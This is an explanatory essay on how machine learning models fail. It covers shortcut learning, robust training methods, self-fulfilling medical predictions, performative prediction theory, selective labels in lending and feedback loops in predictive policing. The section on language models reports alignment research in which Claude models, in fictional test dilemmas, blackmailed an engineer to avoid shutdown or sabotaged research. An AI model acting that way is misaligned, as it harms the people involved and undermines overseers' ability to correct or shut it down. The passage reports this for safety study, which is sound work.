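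The copies differed from one another on the stress tests. If the training data simply favoured a shortcut, all the copies should have depended on it and failed in the same way. The differences appeared in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. A hospital that has validated one model therefore can't assume that a retrained copy with the same test score will be equally safe.

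Underspecification is in one respect the easier problem to fix. In the original scanner example, choosing the sign over the mark lowers test accuracy by 10 points, and a developer would have to persuade the hospital to accept the lower score. When both give the same test accuracy, the developer can choose the sign without lowering the score, but somebody still has to think of a stress test that tells them apart.

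### Training against a shortcut

Developers who already know about a shortcut can change what training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, sorts the training examples into groups and minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the overall average:

min over f of max over g of E[ℓ(f(x), y) | group g].

In the scanner example, the groups would be the four combinations of disease and mark. Predicting from the mark gives no errors in the two groups where it matches the disease, but its worst-group error is 100% because it is always wrong in the other two, which together contain just 500 images. Predicting from the sign gives an error of 15% in every group, so group DRO selects the sign.

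Training a large network to minimise loss on its worst-performing group can fail. As Sagawa, Koh and colleagues explained in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), a network that fits every training example perfectly has no loss in any group, so there is nothing left to improve. When they added stronger regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data so closely, worst-group accuracy improved by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, with little drop in average accuracy.

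The special objective may not be necessary. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, got comparable results from ordinary training after balancing the group sizes. They found that knowing the groups mattered more when choosing among trained models than during training. The balanced X-ray set of Zech and colleagues similarly removed the link between hospital and disease without changing the training method.

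Invariance-based training needs data from several environments, such as hospitals, but doesn't need the shortcut to be labeled. It looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Suppose the mark is right 95% of the time at one hospital and 80% at another, while the sign is right 85% of the time at both. The best rule for converting the mark into a probability then differs between the hospitals, while the same rule for the sign is best at both.

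*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on coloured images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that used only shape could reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label in 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training produced a model with 17% accuracy on the test images, far worse than guessing, while the invariant method reached 67%.

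Broader comparisons did not reproduce that success. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with specialised methods, including group DRO and invariant risk minimisation, on seven image collections. The study used the same kind of network for every method and put equal effort into tuning each one. No method clearly beat ordinary training on average. Wang and colleagues likewise found no general advantage for robust methods on tabular data.

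The difference probably comes from what the developers knew. The coloured digits contained one shortcut, and its strength differed between the two training environments, which revealed it. Real hospitals may differ in dozens of ways that nobody has recorded, and an invariance method cannot distinguish a medical sign from a shortcut that works equally well at every training hospital. Developers also have to choose a method's settings without data from the place where the model will fail. Robust training therefore seems worthwhile for a shortcut that a team can name and label, but I do not expect it to protect against unknown ones.

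DeGrave and colleagues point out that a common approach, training a model to ignore where its data came from, can't work if one source supplies all the positive cases and another all the negative ones. Any feature that distinguishes the classes then also distinguishes the sources, so removing information about the source also removes information about the disease. According to Physics World, the researchers recommend that each institution contribute both positive and negative cases.

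### Language models

Large language models learn from far more varied data than any X-ray classifier, but further training can still change their behaviour more narrowly than developers intend. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this problem in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), which examines alignment training, meaning training that aims to make a model act as its developers want. Their main tests put Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where misconduct would serve a goal. In one, a model with access to company email could blackmail an engineer about an affair to avoid being shut down. In the others, a model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

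Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of test cases. Training on about 10,000 generated transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. Transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind reduced it to about 1%. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits, so a developer who looked only at the original test would have wrongly thought the problem was almost solved.

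In a quite different dataset, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. With 3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), this dataset matched the result of about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. It also produced the best overall score for misconduct on a broader audit. The change of setting can't be the whole explanation, because the rate of misconduct on the original tests rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for it.

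Kutasov and colleagues think the original misconduct arose because earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas the tests had the model acting as an agent with tools. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations made the test scores improve faster, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations. In a test variant about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. These results suggest that good behaviour had become partly tied to the format and names in the training examples. This resembles shortcut learning, although the experiments did not identify a specific shortcut inside the model.

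The same pattern appeared in released models. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

Later work at the company suggests that the difficulty is widespread. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. However, some training does generalise. In another experiment, Anthropic had AI agents search for training methods that would correct specific alignment failures. The best method against deception also improved behaviour on a separate audit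 with longer conversations, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

Small changes to a question can also show that a model's abilities are unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on repeated tries, their average score fell to 85.8%.

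A model can also fail this requirement through occasional random errors, so the drop does not prove that the models use shortcuts. The 85.8% figure is also not an estimate for easy questions in general, because each family was built around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. The errors did have a pattern. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than it did with text.

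## Predictions that change the outcomes they predict

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts when someone acts on it. For example, a model that helps doctors decide whom to treat affects who survives, and its measured accuracy can rise while patients do worse. By contrast, a network that relies on a scanner's mark to detect lung disease doesn't affect who has the disease.

### How withholding treatment can raise AUC

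Suppose a test divides 200 seriously ill patients into two groups of 100. With treatment, 60% of group A and 30% of group B survive. Without it, the rates are 50% and 20%. A hospital that has always treated everyone trains a model on its records, and the model correctly predicts 60% survival for group A and 30% for group B. The treatment is expensive and unpleasant, so the hospital starts reserving it for patients whose predicted survival is above 40%. Group A is still treated, but group B no longer is, and ten more of its patients die.

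AUC here compares survivors with patients who died, and a tie counts as half. Before the change, 60 of the 90 survivors were in group A, and 70 of the 110 patients who died were in group B, so

AUC = (60/90)(70/110) + ½[(60/90)(40/110) + (30/90)(70/110)] ≈ 0.65.

Afterwards, 60 of the 80 survivors are in group A, and 80 of the 120 patients who died are in group B. AUC rises to about 0.71 because the groups' survival rates are now further apart. A hospital that monitored only AUC would think its model had improved.

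In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the old treatment policy. Their main example of a model that is both predicts survival for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare some of them the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the patients who benefit least.

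A change in AUC can be good or bad, depending on who received the treatment before and who receives it now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out every combination for a simple setting in which one yes-or-no feature divides the patients, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same.

| Treated before | Treated with the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
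|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good predicted outcome | Harmful | Beneficial |
| No one | Patients with a good predicted outcome | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone | Patients at high predicted risk | Beneficial | Harmful |
| No one | Patients at high predicted risk | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table leaves out the model's accuracy on old data because that accuracy doesn't affect the answer. Even in simulations with moderate treatment effects, some harmful models raised AUC by more than 0.1.

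AUC can also fall because a model is helping patients. Suppose 30% of a high-risk group and 10% of an equally large low-risk group would have heart attacks, and the model prompts doctors to give the high-risk group a drug that halves its rate. The groups are now harder to tell apart, with rates of 15% and 10%, and AUC falls from about 0.66 to 0.56. Withdrawing the model because of that fall would bring the heart attacks back. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that low scores in use, such as the one Michigan found for Epic's sepsis model, could partly reflect this kind of benefit. That would require clinicians to have acted on the alerts and prevented cases, and differing definitions of sepsis already account for some of the gap.

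### What calibration can and cannot reveal

Checking calibration would have revealed the change in the first example, since the model predicts 30% survival for group B and only 20% now survive. But staying calibrated isn't a sign of success either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if using it makes no difference to anyone's outcome.

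If the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, the same prediction for each group must equal that group's outcome rate in both periods. The two rates are then equal, so either the group's treatment did not change or the treatment does not affect the group's outcomes. A model that improves treatment therefore has to become miscalibrated for the patients it helps.

Loss of calibration is therefore a sign that something has changed, and its direction shows whether outcomes are better or worse than predicted, but not why. Survival in group B might have fallen because sicker patients arrived or because the hospital lost nurses that year. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment has the same weakness. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the most reliable test is a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients'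 outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. They found that guidance from American and European medical regulators focuses on monitoring predictive performance. Such monitoring would miss the harm in the first example if the measure were AUC.

The deeper problem is that the model predicted survival, when the hospital needed to know how much treatment would improve each patient's chance of survival. Treatment raises survival by 10 percentage points in both groups, so predicted survival doesn't show who benefits more. Models that estimate each patient's outcome with and without treatment would address that, but they need either large randomised trials or records of everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome.

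### Predictions that prevent their own correction

Even when a self-fulfilling prediction does no harm, it can prevent doctors from learning whether it was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes transformative prophecies, which change the outcome, from operative ones, which change only how it comes about. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, and the patient dies. The prophecy is transformative if the patient would have survived with treatment and operative if the patient would have died anyway, but the medical record looks the same in both cases.

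*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives a hypothetical example involving venovenous ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. The treatment is scarce and risky, so a hospital might reasonably withhold it from anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival. If a model predicts a chance below 10% for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, they stop receiving ECMO and their survival may get worse. Even if ECMO later improved enough to save many of them, the hospital's own data would never show it, because none of these patients would be receiving the treatment.

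A system that retrains on the results of its own decisions could entrench such errors. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients who received treatment despite a poor prognosis. This can help as long as some doctors still disregard the model. If none do, the data will include no such patients and weighting will fail, just as a lender with no self-employed borrowers on file cannot learn how they repay.

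Alarms have the opposite problem, because a successful alarm makes its own predictions wrong. Suppose a certain kind of patient has an 80% risk of a complication, which an extra check by a nurse reduces to 10%. A model trained on records from before the checks triggers one whenever it predicts a risk above 50%. After a year, only 10% of these patients have had complications. Retrained on that year's data, the model predicts a 10% risk, so the checks stop and the risk returns to 80%. The checks would keep starting and stopping with each retraining on the latest year's data.

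Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij simulated the first round of this cycle in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024). Outcomes improved when the alarm went into use and worsened after naive retraining. They argue that an alarm should estimate the baseline risk, which is the risk a patient would face with the system switched off. Features and outcomes recorded while the alarm is running are not enough to estimate this risk. An analyst needs either a randomised experiment or further variables that account for the alarm's effect and are recorded both with and without the system. In simple cases, a record of what the staff did can be enough.

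### Whether a public forecast can come true

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the problem of predictions that change their own outcomes to Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because a forecast with enough authority would change the economic activity it predicted.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that a published forecast can be correct even if it changes the outcome. Let ŷ be a forecast between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote, and let r(ŷ) be the share the candidate gets once the forecast is public. Since r(ŷ) is also between 0 and 1, the difference r(ŷ) − ŷ is at least zero when ŷ is 0 and at most zero when ŷ is 1. If r is continuous, the difference must be zero somewhere in that range, and the forecast at that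 point comes true.

The nurse's alarm breaks the continuity condition. A predicted risk of 51% triggers the check and one of 50% does not, so the actual risk drops from 80% to 10% as the prediction crosses the threshold. No prediction can be correct, because any prediction above 50% lowers the actual risk to 10% and any other prediction leaves it at 80%.

The 1954 results show that a correct forecast exists but do not give a practical way to find it. They also concern a single public number, whereas a lender's model makes a separate prediction for every applicant and may be too simple to get them all right.

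### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) extended these ideas to machine learning in the paper that introduced performative prediction. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A distribution map, D, gives the data distribution D(θ) that results from deploying the model with those parameters. For a lender that sets interest rates with the model, D(θ) would describe who applies for loans and how many of them default. The basic theory assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, regardless of which models were deployed before it.

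The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = R(θ, D(θ)).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that the stable model produces. In symbols, a stable model θₛ minimises R(θ, D(θₛ)) over θ, with the distribution held fixed. An organisation can check for stability by retraining on data collected under its current model and seeing whether the model stays the same. Checking for optimality is much harder, since data collected under one model doesn't generally show how people would respond to another.

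Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature x is equally likely to be 1 or −1 (in this version), and the model predicts that the coin will land heads with probability ½ + θx. The true probability depends partly on the prediction:

P(heads) = ½ + (μ + εθ)x.

Here μ is the coin's original bias and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. Let μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, and measure loss by the squared difference between the prediction and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. When a model with parameter θ is in use, the best fit to the data is μ + εθ. Retraining from θ = 0 therefore gives 0.1, then 0.125, then about 0.131. The sequence approaches the stable value, which solves θ = μ + εθ:

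θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.1/0.75 ≈ 0.133.

To find the optimal model, write out the performative risk, which simplifies to

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

The performative risk is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. When x = 1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 63.3%, which is also the true rate. The optimal model predicts 70%, but the true rate is 65%. The optimal model still has a lower performative risk, 0.2300 compared with 0.2322, because its exaggerated prediction moves the coin further from 50–50, which makes the coin easier to predict.

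### When retraining settles down

Repeated retraining means deploying a model, collecting the resulting data, fitting a new model to that data and deploying the new model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a stable model under three assumptions.

The first is strong convexity, which means that the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount, γ, as the parameters change. The average loss on any dataset then has a single lowest point, and at a distance r from that point its slope is at least γr. Smoothness, the second assumption, limits how much the data can affect the slope. If a data point moves by some distance, the slope changes by at most β times that distance. (The original proof also requires the slope to vary smoothly with the parameters, but a shorter one by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner does without this.)

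The third assumption, sensitivity, limits how strongly the data distribution responds to the model. If the model's parameters change by some distance, the distribution must shift by at most ε times that distance. The shift here is the earth mover's distance between the old and new distributions, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must be moved to turn one into the other.

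If ε is less than γ/β, exactly one stable model exists, and repeated retraining approaches it from any starting point. After k rounds,

distance to the stable model ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ × starting distance.

If εβ/γ is ½, for example, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

The proof compares two models, θ and φ, that start a distance d apart. By sensitivity, the datasets they produce are at most εd apart. Let G(θ) and G(φ) be the models that result from retraining on each dataset. At G(φ), the slope of the average loss on φ's data is zero, because that is its lowest point. By smoothness, the slope at the same place on θ's data is at most βεd. But strong convexity makes that slope at least γ times the distance between G(φ) and G(θ), the lowest point for θ's data. So

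distance between G(θ) and G(φ) ≤ (εβ/γ)d.

When εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining brings any two models closer together. This makes retraining a contraction, and a standard theorem guarantees that it has exactly one fixed point. That point is the stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged, so retraining moves every other model closer to it.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions doesn't hold. Strong convexity mostly makes training faster in ordinary machine learning, but here it can determine whether retraining settles at all. In one of their examples, the loss is a straight line, so the best parameter is always at one end of the permitted range. Retraining then jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the data responds to the model.

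The theorem assumes that the organisation knows each distribution exactly. With finite samples, retraining still gets close to the stable model with high probability, but the proof requires a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of features. Neural networks are a more serious exception because their loss is not convex in their parameters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that relaxes the convexity requirement by assuming that people respond to a model's predictions, so two networks that make identical predictions have the same effect even if their parameters differ.

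### When retraining overshoots

Suppose a navigation service predicts the delay on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the prediction is high. If the service predicts θ minutes for everyone, the average delay is 10 − 1.5θ minutes. The service retrains by replacing θ with the latest average. A prediction of 4 minutes would be correct, since 10 − 1.5 × 4 = 4. It would also have the lowest expected squared error of any prediction, provided the variance of the delay doesn't depend on θ.

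But a service that starts by predicting 5 minutes never reaches 4. Its next predictions are 2.5, 6.25, 0.63 and 9.06, because each round multiplies the distance from 4 by 1.5 and reverses the direction. The convergence theorem does not apply because the sensitivity, 1.5, exceeds γ/β, which is 1 for squared error. The next value would be −3.6 minutes, an impossible delay. If drivers can at most reduce the delay to zero, the predictions end up alternating between 0 and 10.

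Moving only halfway towards each new average would solve the problem in this case. Starting from 5, the next three predictions would be 3.75, 4.06 and 3.98. Smaller steps work here because the feedback is self-defeating and full retraining overshoots the stable value. They would not help with an equally strong self-fulfilling prediction. If the average were 10 + 1.5θ, each halfway step would still move the prediction further from the stable value.

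Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also discuss how often to deploy an updated model. An organisation can deploy after every small update, or collect more data under the current model and refine the next one offline. Frequent deployment works well when people respond weakly to the model. When they respond strongly, waiting tends to reach a stable model in fewer deployments but requires collecting more data.

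### When only part of the data responds

Most real data changes for other reasons too. Road delays also depend on the weather, and some drivers never check the forecast. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model this by mixing two distributions:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − α)D(θ) + αPₜ.

The first part depends on the model. The second, Pₜ, does not depend on the model but may change over time, as may its share of the data, α. The factor in the convergence theorem provably shrinks from εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ, so data that does not depend on the model makes retraining more stable.

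In the road example, suppose half the data ignores the forecast and keeps an average delay of 10 minutes. The overall average is then

½(10 − 1.5θ) + ½ × 10 = 10 − 0.75θ.

Each retraining now multiplies the distance from the stable value by 0.75. Starting at 5, the predictions go to 6.25, 5.31 and 6.02, and converge to 10/1.75, or about 5.7 minutes.

That prediction is right on average but describes neither half of the data. With a forecast of 5.7 minutes, the half that responds averages a delay of 1.4 minutes, and the other half still averages 10. A service that could tell the two halves apart would do better to predict them separately. Convergence means only that retraining can no longer improve the predictions within the chosen kind of model.

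Changes in the outside world also move the stable prediction. If roadworks raise the unresponsive half's average to 12 minutes, the stable prediction rises from 5.7 to 6.3. Lee and Zrnic therefore measure regret, the total extra loss a series of models incurs compared with the stable model of each period. For repeated retraining, regret is at most a constant times the sum of the starting distance from the stable model and the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining on the latest data works well if the outside world changes slowly, but badly if it changes sharply and often.

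They tested this on records of 30,000 credit-card customers, using a mathematical rule for how customers would alter their features to get better scores. When the external part of the data changed at random each round, retraining did better if that part's share shrank quickly. When the external part stayed fixed, retraining did better with a larger share. These results agree with the theory, but they are not evidence about how real customers behave, because the researchers wrote the rule themselves.

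### Learning a pattern and steering people

An organisation can reduce performative risk in two ways. It can fit present conditions better, or it can change conditions so that outcomes become easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering, and separate them with an identity. If φ is the current model and θ is its replacement, then

PR(θ) = R(θ, D(φ)) + [R(θ, D(θ)) − R(θ, D(φ))].

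The first term is the new model's loss on today's data. The bracket is the change in its loss caused by the data's response to the model. In the coin example, replacing the stable model with the optimal one raises the loss on today's data from 0.2322 to 0.2367. The coin's response then lowers the loss by 0.0067, to 0.2300. The whole improvement comes from steering, so a developer who compared the two models on today's data would reject the better one.

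Steering may matter little if people respond weakly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss changes as the data moves and ε limits how fast the data moves as the model changes. The loss must be strongly convex, with constant γ, but it need not be smooth. As ε approaches zero, so does the distance between the two models.

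Optimal in this sense means easiest to predict, which may be bad for the people concerned. At the hospital that withholds treatment from group B, the retrained model predicts 60% survival for group A and 20% for group B. The 40% threshold still excludes group B, so the model is stable. Its average squared error is 0.200. If the hospital treated everyone, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of 0.225, because survival is harder to predict when the rate is 30% than when it is 20%. The error would be 0.205 if the hospital treated no one and 0.230 if it treated only group B. Performative risk is therefore lowest when group B alone goes untreated, although treating everyone would save ten more lives.

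The usual loss function has no term for those ten lives. Minimizing performative risk makes sense for a forecaster whose goal is accuracy, but the hospital's goal is to keep its patients alive. The hospital could add a term for survival to the loss, or it could choose its treatment policy by its effect on survival and use predictions as only one of the inputs.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect steering with market power. They define an organisation's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in people's data by choosing among a given set of actions. A navigation service with millions of users can shift traffic, whereas a small competitor can mostly only predict it. Under suitable conditions, performative power limits how much an organisation can gain by steering. An experiment on search results has measured one such effect directly, but most estimates would require changing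 a service and observing how its users respond.

Finding an optimal model involves the same difficulty. Lee and Zrnic analyse a method that deploys two slightly different models, for example to two halves of a population, and then moves the parameters towards those of the model with lower loss. The method doesn't need a theory of how people respond, but the organisation has to experiment on them repeatedly. Its guarantees also require the performative risk to be convex, which it may not be even if the ordinary loss is.

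### How little is known about real distribution maps

The theorems depend on the distribution map, but hardly anyone has measured one. In their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) know of no dataset of a distribution map collected by deploying a series of models and observing the response to each. Such a dataset would cover only the models that somebody had tried, and it would become much less useful if the developers changed the type of model. Collecting it could be expensive or unethical. It could also be slow, since loan applicants may take years to learn how a new model works and change their finances.

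Most experiments instead combine real records with an assumed response. Researchers often take data on past borrowers, let each simulated borrower improve certain features at a cost, and check whether retraining converges. Such simulations can confirm the mathematics and show the effect of a stronger response, but they can't show whether ε is 0.01 or 10 for a real lender. The theory also usually assumes that people respond to a model's exact parameters, which few borrowers see. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe versions in which people respond only to predictions, or to the few model decisions they can observe.

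Real data is easier to use when predictions affect outcomes but don't change the features. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. This may raise a student's chance of graduating, but it doesn't change their past grades. In principle, an analyst can treat the prediction as one more feature and estimate how the outcome depends on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite an evaluation of Wisconsin's early-warning system that used this approach to test whether the warnings worked. If they did, students with a high predicted risk should have done better than their other characteristics suggested.

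But a model normally gives the same prediction to every student with the same features, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. Adding some randomness to the predictions would solve this. Predictions that come in a few fixed categories can also help, because similar students on either side of a cut-off get different predictions. Either way, the organisation must have saved its predictions along with the outcomes.

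Intervening more strongly can also make it harder to learn from the results. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that change the sample they learn from, the wider population, or both. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as predicted, which makes the model look accurate, while people in the population do the opposite. The paper's case study uses German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017 to examine employment offices that offer job training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. Effective training makes those predictions wrong. Assigning more people to training raises the upper bound on the gap between the model's error in the sample and its error in the population. The actual gap may be much smaller, but an office that trains more people can guarantee less about how well its model will work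 outside the sample.

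## Models that shape their own training data

A model can distort its own training data without changing anyone's behaviour. A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, so the model that screens applicants also determines which outcomes the lender records. Similar loops arise when police find crimes only where software sends them, and when developers train new models on text generated by older models.

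### Selective labels

Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for cases that an earlier decision let through. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose main example was bail. A court learns whether a released defendant misses a hearing or commits another crime, but it can't learn what a detained defendant would have done.

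Suppose a lender earns €30 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €70 on a default, so it breaks even if 70% of borrowers repay. Each year 600 salaried and 400 self-employed people apply, and 90% of the salaried and 80% of the self-employed would repay. The lender's first model correctly predicts 90% for the salaried but predicts only 60% for the self-employed, so the lender rejects all the self-employed applicants. The next year's training data therefore contains only the 600 loans to salaried borrowers, 540 of whom repaid. The model looks perfectly calibrated on this data, so retraining doesn't correct its error about the self-employed, and the lender keeps rejecting 320 people a year who would have repaid.

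If the model had instead predicted an 80% repayment rate for a group that repays only 60% of the time, the lender would have made the loans, seen the defaults and corrected the model. Retraining therefore tends to remove errors in applicants' favour and keep errors against them.

In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) proved that a lender can't recover from an overly strict first rule if retraining never approves anyone the previous model would have rejected. Many common learning algorithms keep rejecting those people once they make no errors on the accepted cases. The researchers also simulated a new bank that used credit scores between 300 and 820 and needed 70% of its borrowers to repay. If the bank started with a cutoff of 650 or higher, the model it learned from those loans was almost useless for choosing borrowers, however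 many loans the bank had made.

The convergence theorem for repeated retraining assumes that the organisation sees every outcome, so it doesn't cover a lender that sees repayments only on the loans it makes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would repay and nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model. The first model accepts only one type of applicant, who make up 10% of the total. The model has a single parameter, so raising the predicted chance of repayment for that type lowers it for everyone else. Retraining on the accepted loans pushes the parameter to its limit, and the model then gives the other 90% the highest probability of default it can. The paper proposes training on the worst plausible outcomes for rejected applicants. This keeps the model within a bounded distance of the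 right one, but the bound is loose unless the lender has some outside knowledge of how often rejected applicants would repay.

Few lenders measure how misleading their records are. Monedo, an online lender, could do so because it approved 1,967 applications in Spain at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had approved in the usual way. Monedo normally accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the random sample is typical of those applicants, between 16% and 27% of the people it rejected would have repaid.

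When Kozodoi and colleagues tested Monedo's scoring model on accepted loans alone, their estimate of its AUC was off by about 0.12. The error fell to about 0.01 when they also included rejected applicants, using predicted risks in place of the missing outcomes. Guessing the missing outcomes helped much less in training, where the best method raised AUC from 0.798 to 0.817 and treating every rejected applicant as a defaulter lowered it to 0.668.

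### Exploration and its cost

The direct remedy is exploration, or accepting some applicants whom the model would reject and recording what happens. Kilbertus and colleagues showed that a lender can learn the best rule if every kind of applicant has some chance of approval, even if those chances are unequal. A fixed rule such as accepting every hundredth application can provide that chance. The lender can correct for the unequal chances with importance weights, counting a loan that had a 5% chance of approval twenty times.

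In the example, a 5% chance would produce about 20 loans a year to self-employed people. With so few loans, the standard error of the repayment rate is about 9 percentage points, too large to distinguish 80% from the break-even rate of 70%. After five years and 100 loans, the standard error is 4 points, though the lender also has to wait for the last borrowers to repay or default.

If the first model was right and only 60% repay, these loans lose €10 each on average, or €200 a year in total. If 80% repay, they earn money, and lending to all 400 self-employed applicants would bring in €4,000 a year. Exploration looks like good value here because the model could be far off and the lender makes few exploratory loans. Monedo's experiment was more expensive. About 1,300 of its 1,967 random loans went bad, compared with about 770 expected at the usual default rate.

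A simulation of debt collection suggests that a small amount of exploration can reduce performance only slightly. In *JUBILEE* (2026), randomising 8% of a collector's decisions lowered its performance score by 0.5% to 0.6%, or $1.41 to $1.66 per decision. The simulation did not measure the effect on the total cash collected.

Exploration can also be unethical. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that fully randomising bail decisions would mean releasing defendants by a coin flip. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proposes using existing differences between decision-makers instead. If chance determines which loan officer handles an application, the lenient officers' loans show how some of the people whom strict officers reject would have behaved. But this method can't provide outcomes for applicants whom every officer rejects.

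### Policing as an urn

Police records have a similar gap, since an officer in one district can't discover crimes in another. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of balls that represent crime records, red for district A and black for district B. Each day a program draws a ball, puts it back and sends the only officer to the matching district, so each colour's share of the balls is the chance that its district is patrolled. If the officer finds a crime, the program adds another ball of the same colour.

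Suppose the districts have equal crime rates, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because police used to patrol A more often. The next recorded crime is in A with probability 0.6, so the expected share of red balls after it is

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.6.

The same reasoning applies to every later crime, so the expected share of patrols in A stays at 60%. Any single run drifts and settles at a random value, typically within about 5 percentage points of 60%. If the urn had started with only 6 red and 4 black balls, the typical deviation would be 15 points. In either case, someone reading the records could not tell that the districts are equal.

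Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. The odds that the next added ball is black are always 1.1 times the current odds of drawing a black ball, so B's share tends to grow. Ensign and colleagues proved that this share approaches 100%, although allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give B only 52%.

It may take a very long time to get there. Starting from 60 red and 40 black balls, and ignoring random variation, B would need about 65,000 days, nearly 180 years, just to catch up with A. Larger differences in crime and a shorter memory both speed up the process. The researchers also simulated two districts of Oakland with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. They gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate software that trains only on recent records. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the first district,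 although it had only 57% of the crime.

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the officer goes. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives the first Oakland district about 60% of patrols, which is close to the correct 57%. This result assumes residents report crimes at the true rate in both districts.

To correct the loop, Ensign and colleagues draw a second ball whenever the officer finds a crime, and add the record only if the two colours differ. If 60% of patrols go to A, this keeps 40% of the crimes found there and 60% of those found in B. In general, if p is the share of patrols in A, and λ_A and λ_B are the chances of finding a crime on a visit, then

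chance of adding a red ball = p × λ_A × (1 − p)

chance of adding a black ball = (1 − p) × λ_B × p.

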